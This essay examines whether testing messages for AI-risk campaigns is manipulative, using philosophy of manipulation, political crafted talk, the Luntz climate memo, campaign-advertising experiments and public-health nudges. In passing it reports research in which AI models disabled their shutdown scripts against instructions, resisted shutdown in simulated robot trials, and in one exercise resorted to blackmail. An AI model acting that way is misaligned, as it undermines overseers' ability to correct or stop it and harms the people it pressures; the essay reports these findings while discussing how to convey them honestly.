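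The trickery account is more lenient than Klenk's. Under this account, the mathematics teacher who keeps a chant because it raises marks is not manipulative, since she does not lead her pupils into error. Neither is Gorin's politician, who gives voters good arguments only to win their votes, provided she thinks the arguments are good.

This defence does not clear everyone who tells the truth, though. Noggle's ideals cover what people feel and attend to, which an accuracy filter does not check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, and a truthful warning could use at least two of them. One is to put people in an emotional state that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. The other is to direct their attention to something they fear and heighten the fear. If a campaigner thinks a danger deserves steady concern but keeps a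 message because it causes panic, he is manipulating people by his own standards. The Seismic study's advice to use the availability heuristic has the same problem when a campaigner relies on people overestimating how common a harm is.

A filter that fits Noggle's account would therefore also check whether the staff think people should feel as strongly as the message makes them feel, and whether the message directs attention to something that matters for the decision.

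Some campaigners already follow rules of this kind. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, written for a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, forbids rumours and unverified information. It tells members not to claim that AI will take over or predict the year in which human-level AI will arrive. It also tells them to show their own worry and anger, and not to hide their worry to protect their credibility. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion similarly rule out appeals to reasons the speaker does not accept and to emotions the speaker does not share. A group could apply such rules to its messages before testing them.

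### Sincere people with bad ideals

Werner objects that Noggle's account ignores whether the influencer's ideals are good. Noggle himself says that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he believes she ought to feel afraid and inferior. Werner also imagines Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Egon may lie to people or play on their emotions to get them to serve those interests, but he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them. So on Noggle's account he can never manipulate anyone when he pursues his interests, which is hard to believe.

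Werner does not think Noggle can easily repair this. Noggle could require influencers to put themselves in the other person's place before deciding what is ideal for that person. But Noggle would then have to say how far they must do so, and could no longer treat the quality of the influencers' beliefs as irrelevant.

Suppose two campaigners run the same advertisement about AI risk, and both know that it raises readers' estimate of the chance of human extinction from 1% to 30%. The first campaigner thinks the true figure is 50%, so he has moved readers closer to what he believes. The second thinks it is 1%, so she has moved readers away from what she believes. On Noggle's account, only the second manipulates her readers, although the advertisement has the same effect on both groups.

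Noggle can reply that lying also works this way, and that people can be at fault for forming their beliefs carelessly without being manipulators. The reply is reasonable as an account of what "manipulation" means, but it offers readers little protection. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, judge manipulation by whether the mental state is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. That standard would treat the two campaigners alike, but it requires a correct answer about the chance of extinction, which experts disagree about.

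An accuracy filter can partly avoid this problem if it relies on more than the staff's sincerity. The staff could write down the evidence for each claim and ask someone outside the campaign, ideally someone less worried about AI, to check it. A reviewer can check whether a message presents one expert's estimate as the general view, even though she cannot settle the chance of extinction.

The account also has trouble with pressure, because nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but need not trick anyone. PauseAI advises members to make individuals feel responsible for preventing disaster, which some readers might experience as a guilt trip. Barnhill calls it manipulation when a father makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty about a holiday in Brazil that she cancels it, but not when he makes her feel guilty enough to return money she has embezzled. In the second case, the guilt fits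 what Janice did. Whether guilt fits someone who has never written to a politician about AI depends on how much one person can reasonably do.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. Appealing to a person's self-interest can make her more selfish than she ought to be, and Barnhill does not think this is necessarily manipulation. She therefore adds that the influence must make people fall short in ways that typically go against their self-interest, or probably do so in the circumstances. Suppose a message about layoffs leads a reader to care more about her own job than about a danger to everyone. If the campaigner thinks the reader's priorities are wrong, Noggle's account counts the message as manipulation, but Barnhill's probably does not.

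### The argument that some wording is unavoidable

Defenders of message testing can also point out that every writer has to choose some words over others. A writer who refuses to test still chooses an opening sentence, and that sentence will influence readers too. It seems odd to blame someone for choosing carefully when the alternative is guesswork.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument about nudges. A surgeon, like the doctor in Gorin's example, has to quote the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she quotes both, she must give one first. Defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the wording deliberately is not manipulative.

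The encyclopedia replies with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that does not excuse him. Likewise, people cannot avoid influencing each other in some ways that have nothing to do with reasons, but this alone does not entitle anyone to use such influence on purpose.

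The reply defeats the argument as stated, but it does not show that deliberate influence is always wrong, since Jones could also have used the crush to push someone clear of the closing door. His push was wrong because of its purpose and its effect on his rival. Similarly, a surgeon could choose her words because patients understand them best, or because they make patients more likely to sign the consent form.

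Giving both figures answers much of the worry about the surgeon, because a patient who hears that 90 of every 100 patients survive and 10 die does not have to work out one figure from the other. But the order may still matter. Suppose 70 of 100 patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival figure first, and 60 of another 100 agree when they hear the death figure first. The order would then decide the choice of about ten patients in every hundred. A surgeon who knew this and always began with survival would be steering those patients.

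She could toss a coin to decide the order. The order would still influence patients, but she would no longer be using it to get the answer she wants. Asking patients to explain both figures in their own words before they decide would probably be better, since this might reduce the order's influence.

The surgeon is easier to defend on Noggle's account than on Gorin's. If she thinks patients are more afraid of a 10% risk of death than they should be, beginning with survival moves their fear towards what she considers ideal. That seems too lenient, because patients should largely decide for themselves how much risk to accept for a longer life, and the surgeon's medical training does not qualify her to judge how afraid someone else should be of dying.

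The problem is harder for campaigns. The surgeon can give both figures because they describe the same fact, but a warning about lost jobs and a warning about AI systems that hack computers describe different facts. A 30-second advertisement can't cover every danger, and leaving one out may change what people think is most important. Even accurate information can steer people in this way. A nutrition label, for example, may lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste. A campaign can reduce the problem by linking its advertisement to a fuller account, although few viewers may read it.

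### Testing as a way of listening

A better argument for testing is that writers are poor judges of what strangers will understand. People who have worked on AI for years forget which ideas they once found strange. They may write a sentence that is true as they mean it but that ordinary readers understand differently. Testing shows them what readers took it to mean.

In their briefings, Palisade's staff wanted to show people that AI models can reason, so they gave a model a graduate-level mathematics problem and let the audience watch it work. The demonstration made little impression. People could not follow the problem, and solving it seemed like the kind of thing computers do anyway. The staff then switched to a simple cipher. Participants thought for a minute or two about how they would crack it, then watched the model try one idea after another and solve it, usually faster than they could.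 Both demonstrations were honest, but people could learn more from the second because they understood what the model was doing.

A staff member said that participants often insisted beforehand that AI could not be creative or really think, but stopped raising this objection after seeing the cipher. The staff member suspected that many would still say AI can't be creative if asked. They may have realised that the objection mattered less than they had thought, or they may have been impressed and lost interest in arguing. Asking participants afterwards what the demonstration had shown them would help distinguish these explanations.

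The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, describes a long-standing worry that people who design mass communication may care more about getting an idea accepted than about how they do it. This is an obvious concern in marketing, but McKenna thinks it applies to science communication too. Scientists who want the public to support science may be tempted to hide complications or even to be dishonest, and so may health officials when a vaccination programme depends on public cooperation. The worry also applies to a team that calls its work listening but records only whether people came to agree.

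McKenna points out that much of what anyone knows comes from other people and that complete intellectual independence is unrealistic, so he does not conclude that people should make up their minds without help. He borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which sets four conditions: the speaker causes the listener to adopt an attitude, the speaker does so only by giving reasons, the listener adopts the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this.

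A test that measures only agreement provides evidence for the first condition, but it cannot show whether listeners recognised a reason or were moved by something else, such as the tone of a sentence. A team could learn more by asking people why they changed their minds and checking whether their answers match the reasons in the message. People do not always know why, but their answers would at least reveal some misunderstandings.

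McKenna also argues that persuasion is difficult because people look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, and he notes that studies of political persuasion usually find small effects. If he is right, a tested message is unlikely to override anyone's judgment. A manipulative message would then be less dangerous, but trying to manipulate people would be just as disrespectful.

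Defenders can add that a true message doesn't inform people unless they take it in. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the alignment-science team at Anthropic, a company that builds AI models, about an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail. The team member said the purpose was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers. The Engagious dial tests also support this point, since conservatives who had dismissed the executives' warnings listened once the script described a real incident.

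This defence gives a good reason to test whether people notice, understand and remember a message, but a weaker reason to test whether they agree with it. Someone can understand a warning and still reject it, and a campaign that drops the warning for that reason is no longer trying only to inform. A defender who wants to justify choosing among true messages by how much they raise support has to return to the trickery account and argue that more support brings people closer to the truth.

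### The dispute over Palisade

Palisade Research published a fundraising appeal in December 2025, and readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, argued about whether the organisation was informing the public or persuading it. Palisade said in the appeal that it was building a team to make engaging and accurate videos that help people understand the situation. It was also open about its political hope that a better-informed public could push companies and governments towards more responsible decisions.

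One commenter said that Palisade was trying to persuade people and called this "pretty fraught". Another pictured Palisade interviewing people and giving them the information that they, following their own curiosity, found useful. This commenter said they usually opposed organisations that persuade but supported Palisade because it seemed close to that picture. The first commenter believed that Palisade was aiming to be honest but not to be so hands-off.

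A member of Palisade's staff then rejected the gentler picture too. The staff member said they had sometimes done something like it, but had used most of the test sessions to make Palisade's own explanation easier to understand. The staff member compared this to a teacher who has a lesson plan but will leave it when the class needs something else.

Another critic challenged the research behind the explanations, describing Palisade's method as a short computer program that keeps changing an experiment until the result looks scary and then publishes it. The staff member replied that Palisade looks for results that are possible with current models, bear on its actual reasons for concern, and make an impression on non-experts. The staff member added that an emotional reaction was useful mainly as a sign that the evidence had changed someone's picture of AI, and that Palisade would also publish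 a surprising result that hurt its political case. When the critic pointed out that most of the older work on Palisade's website consisted of scary stories, the staff member largely agreed but said the organisation had since changed its focus.

A colleague at Palisade defended starting research with a view. Researchers who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer may want to prove it because they think it is true and important, but good researchers will still report results that contradict their view. The colleague added that Palisade publishes transcripts and code so that others can check its experiments.

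Those are real safeguards, and Palisade's refusal to describe itself as neutral makes its account more believable. But the critic conceded from the start that an organisation could follow the scary-result program without overstating anything it published. If a team tries 20 versions of an experiment and describes only the most alarming one, every sentence of its report can be accurate, yet readers will still get a wrong idea of how AI models usually behave unless they also hear about the other 19.

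### True in every word

For example, Palisade Research found that some advanced AI models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, even when explicitly told not to. Suppose a campaign tests this message: "In experiments, AI models disabled their shutdown scripts after being told not to." The sentence is true and would probably do well, but some readers may conclude that people can no longer switch off the AI systems they use today. In the LessWrong discussion, one of Palisade's own staff said that they do not think current models are dangerous in the ways that worry them most, which involve losing control of AI.

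The sentence could pass or fail an accuracy filter, depending on how the campaign applies the words "not misleading". A fact-checker who compares the sentence with the research will approve it. The campaign will find the problem only if it asks readers what they now believe, so a careful filter needs a comprehension test that covers what readers inferred as well as what the message said.

The test can also reveal a misunderstanding that the campaigner honestly did not expect. Suppose 60 of 100 readers say, after reading his sentence, that today's AI can no longer be switched off. If he keeps the sentence because that belief raises support, he is manipulating people on Noggle's account, since he wants them to believe something he thinks is false. If he regrets the misunderstanding but keeps the sentence for its other merits, he still knows that it misleads readers, but the verdict is less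 clear because Noggle's account concerns what he intends.

The campaign could repair the message by adding that the behaviour appeared in tests and that researchers do not consider today's models a threat to human control. It could also mention Palisade Research's later work with a robot, in which explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not end it. More information does not always help, though. Barnhill describes a member of Congress who buries her listeners in acronyms and obscure programmes, then holds up an alarming chart and tells them that the economy will collapse if a bill passes. Listeners who can't follow the details are likely to accept her summary. The campaign should therefore also test whether the longer version corrects the mistake or only makes the message harder to follow.

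On the trickery account, a campaigner who leaves his readers' mistake about today's systems uncorrected and relies on it is manipulating them, even if they end up exactly as worried as they ought to be. He might think that the public worries far too little about future AI, and that the false belief brings people's overall fear closer to what it should be. In Noggle's terms, one lever has moved away from its ideal setting and another has moved towards it. But if the second movement could make up for the first, an outright lie would not count as manipulation whenever it produced the right amount of fear. The account therefore has to be applied to each belief separately.

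## The democratic objection, drawn from political message testing

Klenk and Noggle both ask what a speaker does to a listener. Some political scientists worry instead that message testing can weaken the public's control over the people who govern, even if no single voter has much to complain about.

Suppose an official wants to pass a law that 60 percent of voters oppose. Her pollster tests 20 accurate descriptions of the law and finds one that lowers opposition to 45 percent. She uses that description in every speech, passes the law and says she is carrying out the voters' wishes. Nobody has lied to the voters, and any of them could have read the bill. But she knew from her first poll that most voters did not want the law, and she used that knowledge to change their minds rather than to revise the law.

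### Crafted talk

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the American political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that politicians mostly pursue policies that they and their supporters already favour, and use polls and focus groups to find the words that will win the public over. They call this practice crafted talk. Commentators at the time complained that politicians slavishly followed the polls, but Jacobs and Shapiro report that two leading pollsters, the Republican Frank Luntz and Bill Clinton's adviser Dick Morris, readily admitted to crafted talk. The pollsters said that politicians use a poll "to reshape your argumentation for the program so that the public supports it", not to reshape the programme itself.

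Officials who do this appear to follow public opinion while pursuing a policy they chose without consulting it. Jacobs and Shapiro call this manipulation, using a definition from the political scientist John Zaller, under which politicians manipulate people by leading them to opinions those people would give up if they knew the best evidence and analysis. Unlike Klenk's and Noggle's accounts, this standard does not depend on the speaker's motives or ideals. If well-informed voters would have supported the official's law, she has not manipulated them in Zaller's sense, although she ignored what they wanted when she chose it.

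Crafted talk mostly works by priming, which means drawing attention to one consideration so that people judge a proposal by it. Republicans in the 1990s talked about "big government" to remind people of their unease about it. A voter might distrust government and also want cheaper medical care. If she hears about big government every day, she may judge a health bill by her distrust without changing her mind about either.

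Jacobs and Shapiro do not think politicians are very good at using opinion research to win support. Clinton's White House tracked public opinion carefully to decide how to present its health care plan, yet support for the plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. They blame the polarized debate and its press coverage, which turned people's attention from the country's needs to fears about their own care. They also found that crafted talk works better against a new policy than for one, because opponents only have to make people uncertain.

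Political message testing can harm democracy even when the messages fail to persuade. Politicians who are confident that they can persuade the public are more willing to ignore what most people want. Journalists notice that the messages are staged and report on strategy and conflict instead of the policy, and the public becomes more distrustful. Voters also find it harder to punish politicians for unpopular policies when those politicians have obscured their positions.

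*Do politicians pander?* (2000), a review in *Critical Review*, objects that the case studies in Jacobs and Shapiro's book show public opinion constraining leaders more than the two claim. It adds that leaders may be able to ignore the public partly because voters know so little about policy. Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders must sometimes act without public guidance, or even against ill-informed opinion. They cite Franklin Roosevelt, who armed merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War. But they object to leaders who ignore the public on a growing list of policies without explicitly justifying it.

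### Luntz's memo on climate change

Luntz later wrote a well-known example of this kind of advice in a memo to Republicans from about 2002. He warned that the environment was probably the issue on which the party, and President George W. Bush in particular, was most vulnerable. He suggested that the party change how it talked about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, and stricter regulation, without suggesting that it drop its opposition to either.

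Speakers were advised to first convince people that they cared about the environment. They were to call themselves "conservationists", because many Americans associated "environmentalist" with extremism, and to describe what regulation would cost parents, pensioners and truckers. They were to say "climate change" instead of "global warming" because it sounded less frightening; to one focus-group participant, it sounded like a trip from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale.

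Some of the advice was more responsive to voters. Luntz found that people loved parks and open spaces and urged Republicans to champion them. A party that followed this advice sincerely would have moved closer to what the public wanted, so the same research can serve either purpose.

In the most notorious passage, Luntz wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and that voters would change their views if they came to think the matter was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a main issue. According to CorpWatch's *USA: Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*, he also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against the party but had "not yet closed", which left time to challenge the science. Luntz could see where the evidence was heading. His advice was manipulation by Zaller's standard, because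 the opinion he wanted to preserve depended on the public not knowing what scientists were concluding.

The advice to say "climate change" is harder to judge. The phrase is accurate, so it would pass an accuracy filter, but Luntz recommended it because it worried people less. Public worry gave Republicans a reason to reconsider their policy, and the new phrase could reduce that worry without any change to the policy.

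He meant the phrase "climate change" to make the problem seem less urgent, but it may have made it easier for Republicans to accept that the problem exists. The think tank Sightline described later research, led by the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt, which found Republicans far more likely to say that "climate change" is happening than that "global warming" is.

In 2006, an interviewer for Frontline's *Frank Luntz* read Luntz the passage on scientific certainty in his memo, and he confirmed that he had written it. He said he wrote it in the late 1990s, when the science was uncertain. At least part of the memo was written later, since it discusses Bush's November 2001 decision about arsenic in drinking water. Luntz said he would not include the passage today, but he still called it "a great memo". When the interviewer asked whether people who went on disputing the science were on the wrong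 path, he said no, because he was "a language guy" and left policy to others.

By 2019 Luntz had gone further. According to thinc.blog's *Darkness into Light* (2019), he told a committee of Senate Democrats, "I was wrong in 2001," and asked people to stop using what he had written. In *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he described waking at night to find a fire less than a mile from his home in Los Angeles. He offered to help the Democrats with their message, advising them to replace "sustainability" with a "cleaner, safer, healthier world" and to talk about the benefits of action, since, he said, frightening people paralyses them. Eos' *Senate Dems Seek Guidance on Climate Messaging from Republicans* adds that he wanted "solving climate change" to replace "ending global warming". Not everyone welcomed his change of heart, and The New Republic headlined its article *Reformed Climate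 Deniers Don't Deserve Redemption*.

His new slogan closely resembled "a cleaner, safer, healthier environment". In the Frontline interview, he had said that this language came from the research behind the memo. He had therefore recommended almost the same words to Republicans who opposed climate regulation and to Democrats who wanted it. The promise is popular partly because people with opposite views can agree with it, but a voter who hears a candidate make it cannot tell from those words how the candidate will vote.

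### How much testing helps

Luntz relied heavily on focus groups, which cannot show whether a phrase changes anyone's vote. Campaigns have since turned to randomized experiments. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

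Each respondent saw either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public-service video, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a 0-to-100 scale. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so the campaigns could not hide their failures. Four of the authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the company had agreed in advance that the academics could publish whatever they found.

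The table gives the average effect of an advertisement and the standard deviation, which measures how much the true effects differ between advertisements. The campaigns tested about four advertisements per experiment, so the last column estimates the effect of the best of four. This estimate assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the campaign correctly identifies the best advertisement.

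| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.27 points | 1.42 points | 3.7 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 points | 0.47 points | 1.7 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 points | 0.34 points | 1.2 points |

The best of four advertisements is thus 40% to 65% more persuasive than the average, but in the 2020 elections that difference is only half a point or less. A real test would often miss the best advertisement. In the presidential experiments, an average of 717 people saw each advertisement, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of a third of a point. The researchers could estimate the standard deviation because they combined hundreds of results.

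These effects are also much larger than those of real-life advertising. People in a survey watch the whole video and answer questions immediately, while people at home may leave the room or forget the video over the following weeks. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms that the researchers divide survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field. An effect of 1.5 points in a survey would therefore shrink to about 0.015 points.

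Hewitt and colleagues also looked for general rules about what persuades. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, anger, use of facts and type of speaker. The researchers checked 39 times whether a feature had a consistent effect across different sets of elections, and found only one that did. Pushier advertisements made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 elections, but did not consistently win votes. AI campaigners should therefore be cautious about treating the Seismic ranking from October 2025 as a lasting guide to what works.

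Professionals do not seem able to fill this gap with experience. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared people's predictions with the results of a large experiment. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), they collected 172 messages that practitioners had used on 21 issues, including border security, student debt and legal marijuana. They then randomly assigned 23,167 people to see messages on three of the issues or no messages, and asked for their opinions.

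Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted which messages would work. Both groups did barely better than chance, even though 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Practitioners with more experience, or with expertise in the issue, were no more accurate than the others.

A campaign that relies on its staff's judgment is thus choosing more or less at random as far as persuasion is concerned. This limited what crafted talk could achieve before experiments became common, and it means that a campaign gains a new ability when it starts to run them. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest races for the House of Representatives in 2018, and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022.

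### Small effects and large budgets

Tested messages have small effects, so it is hard to argue that they overpower anyone. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman looked at 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections almost never persuades meaningful numbers of people to change their choice of candidate. A voter who sees one tested advertisement will very probably vote the same way she would have without it.

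The democratic objection, however, concerns elections and laws, which can depend on a small number of people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a typical Senate campaign could gain from testing. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent, an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and a test costs $2.50 per respondent.

At $200 a vote, a campaign with $1 million wins 5,000 votes without testing and 6,581 if it spends the best share of its budget on experiments. A campaign with $5 million goes from 25,000 votes to about 40,200, because it can afford to make and test more advertisements and then show the best one to more people. Testing therefore increases the larger campaign's advantage from five times as many votes to about six times as many.

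Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections. Testing would help rich campaigns more than poor ones even if every advertisement were fair and informative, so this harm does not depend on manipulation. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the simulation assumes that advertisements' effects vary as much, relative to their average, in the field as in surveys. The researchers say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption.

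The small effects might also be a poor guide to AI policy. The archive contains only advertisements about candidates, and most voters already have firm loyalties to a party. The largest effects appeared in 2018, in races where many people probably knew little about the candidates. Jacobs and Shapiro similarly think people's views of specific new proposals are easier to change than their values. Many people have never thought about whether AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents, so a well-chosen description of that rule could affect their opinion more than an advertisement affects their vote for president. But such opinions may change again as soon as people hear the other side.

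### The replies

Voters know that campaigns want something from them, so they do not expect an advertisement to be balanced, just as a jury does not expect the defence lawyer to argue for the prosecution. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that people who treat political persuasion as manipulation implicitly deny that election campaigns are legitimate and insult the voters whom campaigns persuade.

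This is a good answer to anyone who thinks voters are helpless, but a weaker one to Jacobs and Shapiro, who also think the public is hard to move and worry about what politicians do when they try to move it. Discounting also does harm, because a voter who assumes that every warning comes from a pollster will discount an accurate warning from someone who has never used a pollster. This is a particular problem for people who warn about AI, since they want the public to believe something alarming that most people cannot check.

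Another reply is that campaigns answer each other. If one side leaves out an important fact, the other has a reason to supply it, and voters hear more than either side would have told them. This happened with Clinton's health plan, although Jacobs and Shapiro do not think it left the public better informed. Such answers can affect public support. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of many studies, finds that evidence against a policy lowers support about as much as evidence for it raises support. It also warns that researchers still know little about what happens when people hear both kinds of evidence in ordinary life.

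Rivals will not correct everything, though. They have little reason to correct a mistake that helps them both, and they can answer only if they can afford to reach the same voters. Both parties had pollsters on climate change, but this did not always make the debate clearer. The Washington Times (2009) reported on a memo from Democratic pollster Stan Greenberg's firm, based on 12 focus groups. The firm advised Democrats to play down global warming when promoting their energy bill, to stop saying "green" and "cap-and-trade", and to talk about the economy. With Luntz's advice on one side and Greenberg's on the other, voters could have followed the whole argument and heard little about the danger the bill was meant to reduce.

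Environmental groups tested their language too. Grist described one report on such testing, from the nonprofit ecoAmerica and its partners, as a sign that climate communication was becoming less like science and more like ordinary political messaging.

Campaigners often reply, more practically, that their opponents test, so a side that refuses will lose. The simulation shows why this is persuasive. If two rival campaigns each have $1 million and only one tests, that campaign gains an advantage of about 1,580 votes. If both test, each wins about 6,580 votes and neither gains an advantage. Each campaign therefore does better by testing, whether or not its rival does. A campaign that stops on its own loses votes without restoring the kind of debate that existed before testing.

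The argument justifies testing but does little to settle what a campaign may test for or which messages it may use. A campaign can match its rival's testing and still reject misleading messages, as an athlete can match a rival's training without taking drugs. A campaign also usually loses less by rejecting the top-scoring message than by refusing to test at all, because the second-best message may be almost as persuasive. If the argument excused anything a rival does, it would also excuse Luntz's advice on scientific certainty.

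### Testing in AI politics

The reply also depends on whether the opponents test their own messages. The most prominent opponent in American AI politics is Leading the Future, a political action committee formed in 2025 with money from AI investors and executives to support candidates friendly to the industry. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, an organisation with a large advertising budget has a strong financial reason to test its messages. That makes testing likely, but it doesn't show that Leading the Future tests its messages or what any tests have found.

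Technology companies use the same tools. Semafor's *New study shoots down popular Democratic theories* reports that Swayable lists Amazon and Meta among its commercial clients, and that a brand manager for Thomas' English muffins used it to test rough advertisements. Amazon and Meta both develop AI, but they may have hired Swayable to help sell other products, so this doesn't show that either has tested arguments about AI regulation.

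Much more is public about tests of warnings than about industry tests. The Seismic Foundation and its partners published their ranking with the method and sample size. Engagious published a summary of its dial tests, which also tried an optimistic opposing script. But according to Hewitt and colleagues, the vast majority of campaign experiments remain private, so we can tell little from published results about how many tests industry has run or whether people who worry about AI do most of the testing.

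A group that warns about AI can reasonably assume that a well-funded opponent will test messages, and can prepare for that. It should not state as fact that the opponent is testing unless it has evidence, particularly when it asks the public to trust its other claims. The group also has less to gain from testing than a large campaign does. If it can only just pay for a pilot like Common Signals, it may be unable to afford enough advertising to make much use of the results.

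### Fixed policies and open aims

AI risk groups resemble Jacobs and Shapiro's politicians in that they usually decide what they want before they test, so the audience can influence their wording much more easily than their goals. PauseAI would not drop its call for a halt to more powerful AI if a panel disliked the idea. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people act, not whether the public thought action was needed.

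That is less troubling in an advocacy group than in a government. An elected official owes voters some responsiveness, and crafted talk lets her fake it. PauseAI holds no office and has put its demand in its name, so it clearly does not take its policy from opinion polls. Environmental charities and trade unions also decide what to campaign for and then look for a good way to say it. A democracy needs groups like these to raise issues most people have not yet considered.

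The groups may also face less public opposition than politicians who need crafted talk. If the small Engagious sessions are representative, many people already support some of what the groups ask for. A group that finds new words for a policy people already want is not overriding their wishes. Its messaging is more like crafted talk when it wants something the public opposes, such as a long halt that would make useful products more expensive, and looks for wording that will get people to accept it.

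Some AI risk groups could claim the exception that Jacobs and Shapiro allow for leaders who act ahead of public opinion, because these groups believe they have noticed a danger that most people have not. Jacobs and Shapiro expect such leaders to justify themselves openly and let the public judge their arguments. A group that relies on this exception therefore has to explain why it thinks AI could escape human control, even if another message scores higher in testing.

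The groups come closest to crafted talk when they take their results to lawmakers. Suppose a campaign about lost jobs persuades 65% of voters to support "stronger AI rules", and the group then cites that figure in favour of a bill that limits the training of very large AI models and does nothing for workers. The lawmakers will think they are responding to the public, but the voters were asking for help with their jobs.

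## The conditional view, drawn from public-health campaigns

Health agencies also decide what they want people to do before they choose the wording. An agency that wants smokers to quit may test ten leaflets and print the one that gets the most smokers to try quitting. Few people object, because the agency has good evidence about smoking and the smokers benefit if the leaflet works. On the conditional view, which is common in public-health ethics, whether tested persuasion is acceptable depends on facts like these.

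People can hold this view even if they think such persuasion is manipulative. In *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, Witte tells fellow health-communication researchers that their ultimate goal is to manipulate people into healthy behaviour, whatever they prefer to call it, and that they need to work out how to do this ethically. In *The use of persuasion in public health communication* (2012), Rossi and Yudell review the objections and reach a milder conclusion, that persuasion is a problem in some circumstances but not in itself.

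### The conditions

The most detailed account of those circumstances is *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022), written by a group based mainly at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. It begins with the slogan "masks save lives", which encourages people to wear masks but does not help them judge how well masks work. The researchers think that persuading and informing are both reasonable aims, but that an agency sometimes has to choose between them.

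On the conditional view, persuasion is harder to justify when it is uncertain whether the recommended behaviour does more good than harm. It is easier to justify when the risk is large or when the behaviour affects other people, as drunk driving does. An agency should also be confident that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons for persuading, and it should publish those reasons. The people affected should have a say, and the message should not be excessive for the risk.

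These requirements can be put as five questions:

1. How strong is the evidence for the danger and for the proposed remedy?
2. Does the speaker have a public mandate, or at least aims that well-informed people would accept?
3. Does the person addressed benefit, or does that person's behaviour endanger others?
4. Is the message in proportion to the risk?
5. Is the speaker open about trying to persuade, and about why?

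All five assume that the message has already passed a check for accuracy. Oxman and colleagues say that hiding a serious, well-documented side effect of a vaccine would be manipulative even if the vaccine clearly did far more good than harm. Health agencies do not always meet this standard, and advertising rules do not force them to. The US Food and Drug Administration made the producers of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu state on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduce complications. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could still tell the public that they do reduce complications.

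Oxman and colleagues also want agencies to test important messages, but mainly to make sure that people understand them correctly and find them helpful. That is closer to a comprehension test than to a search for the most persuasive wording. Agencies also test for persuasiveness. One American campaign compared masks to helmets and seatbelts because a survey had found the comparison effective.

### A flu shot "reserved for you"

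In autumn 2020, Katherine Milkman, Mitesh Patel and colleagues tested 19 sets of text messages encouraging patients to get a flu vaccine. They called it a megastudy because it compared many teams' ideas on the same population at the same time. Patients received the texts in the three days before a doctor's appointment, while a control group received only the usual appointment reminders. Across 47,306 patients, the texts raised vaccination by an average of 5%, according to *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021). The most effective set reminded patients twice and said that a flu shot was reserved for them.

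This was a much better test of persuasion than a survey, because the researchers used medical records to see who had been vaccinated. Patel, Milkman and colleagues (2022) later reported results for the whole flu season, covering 74,811 patients, in *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages*. In the control group, which got no extra text, 29.7% were vaccinated at their appointment or in the three days before it. The texts raised that by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the best text raised it by 3.1.

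The text with the highest score may have come first by chance. Patel and colleagues could not rule out that all 19 texts worked equally well. Each went to about 3,740 patients, and the reported margin of error implies that chance would typically shift a text's result by about 0.65 points. If every text had a true effect of 1.8 points, the highest of the 19 results would still average about 3.0 points, almost exactly what the top text scored.

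Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested the wording directly in a smaller experiment within the megastudy, reported in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*. They compared a text saying that a flu shot "has been reserved for you" with a nearly identical one saying that flu shots "will be available". The vaccination rate was 34.6% among patients who got the first text, 33.2% among those who got the second and 31.3% among those who got neither. The 1.4-point difference between the two texts was not statistically significant.

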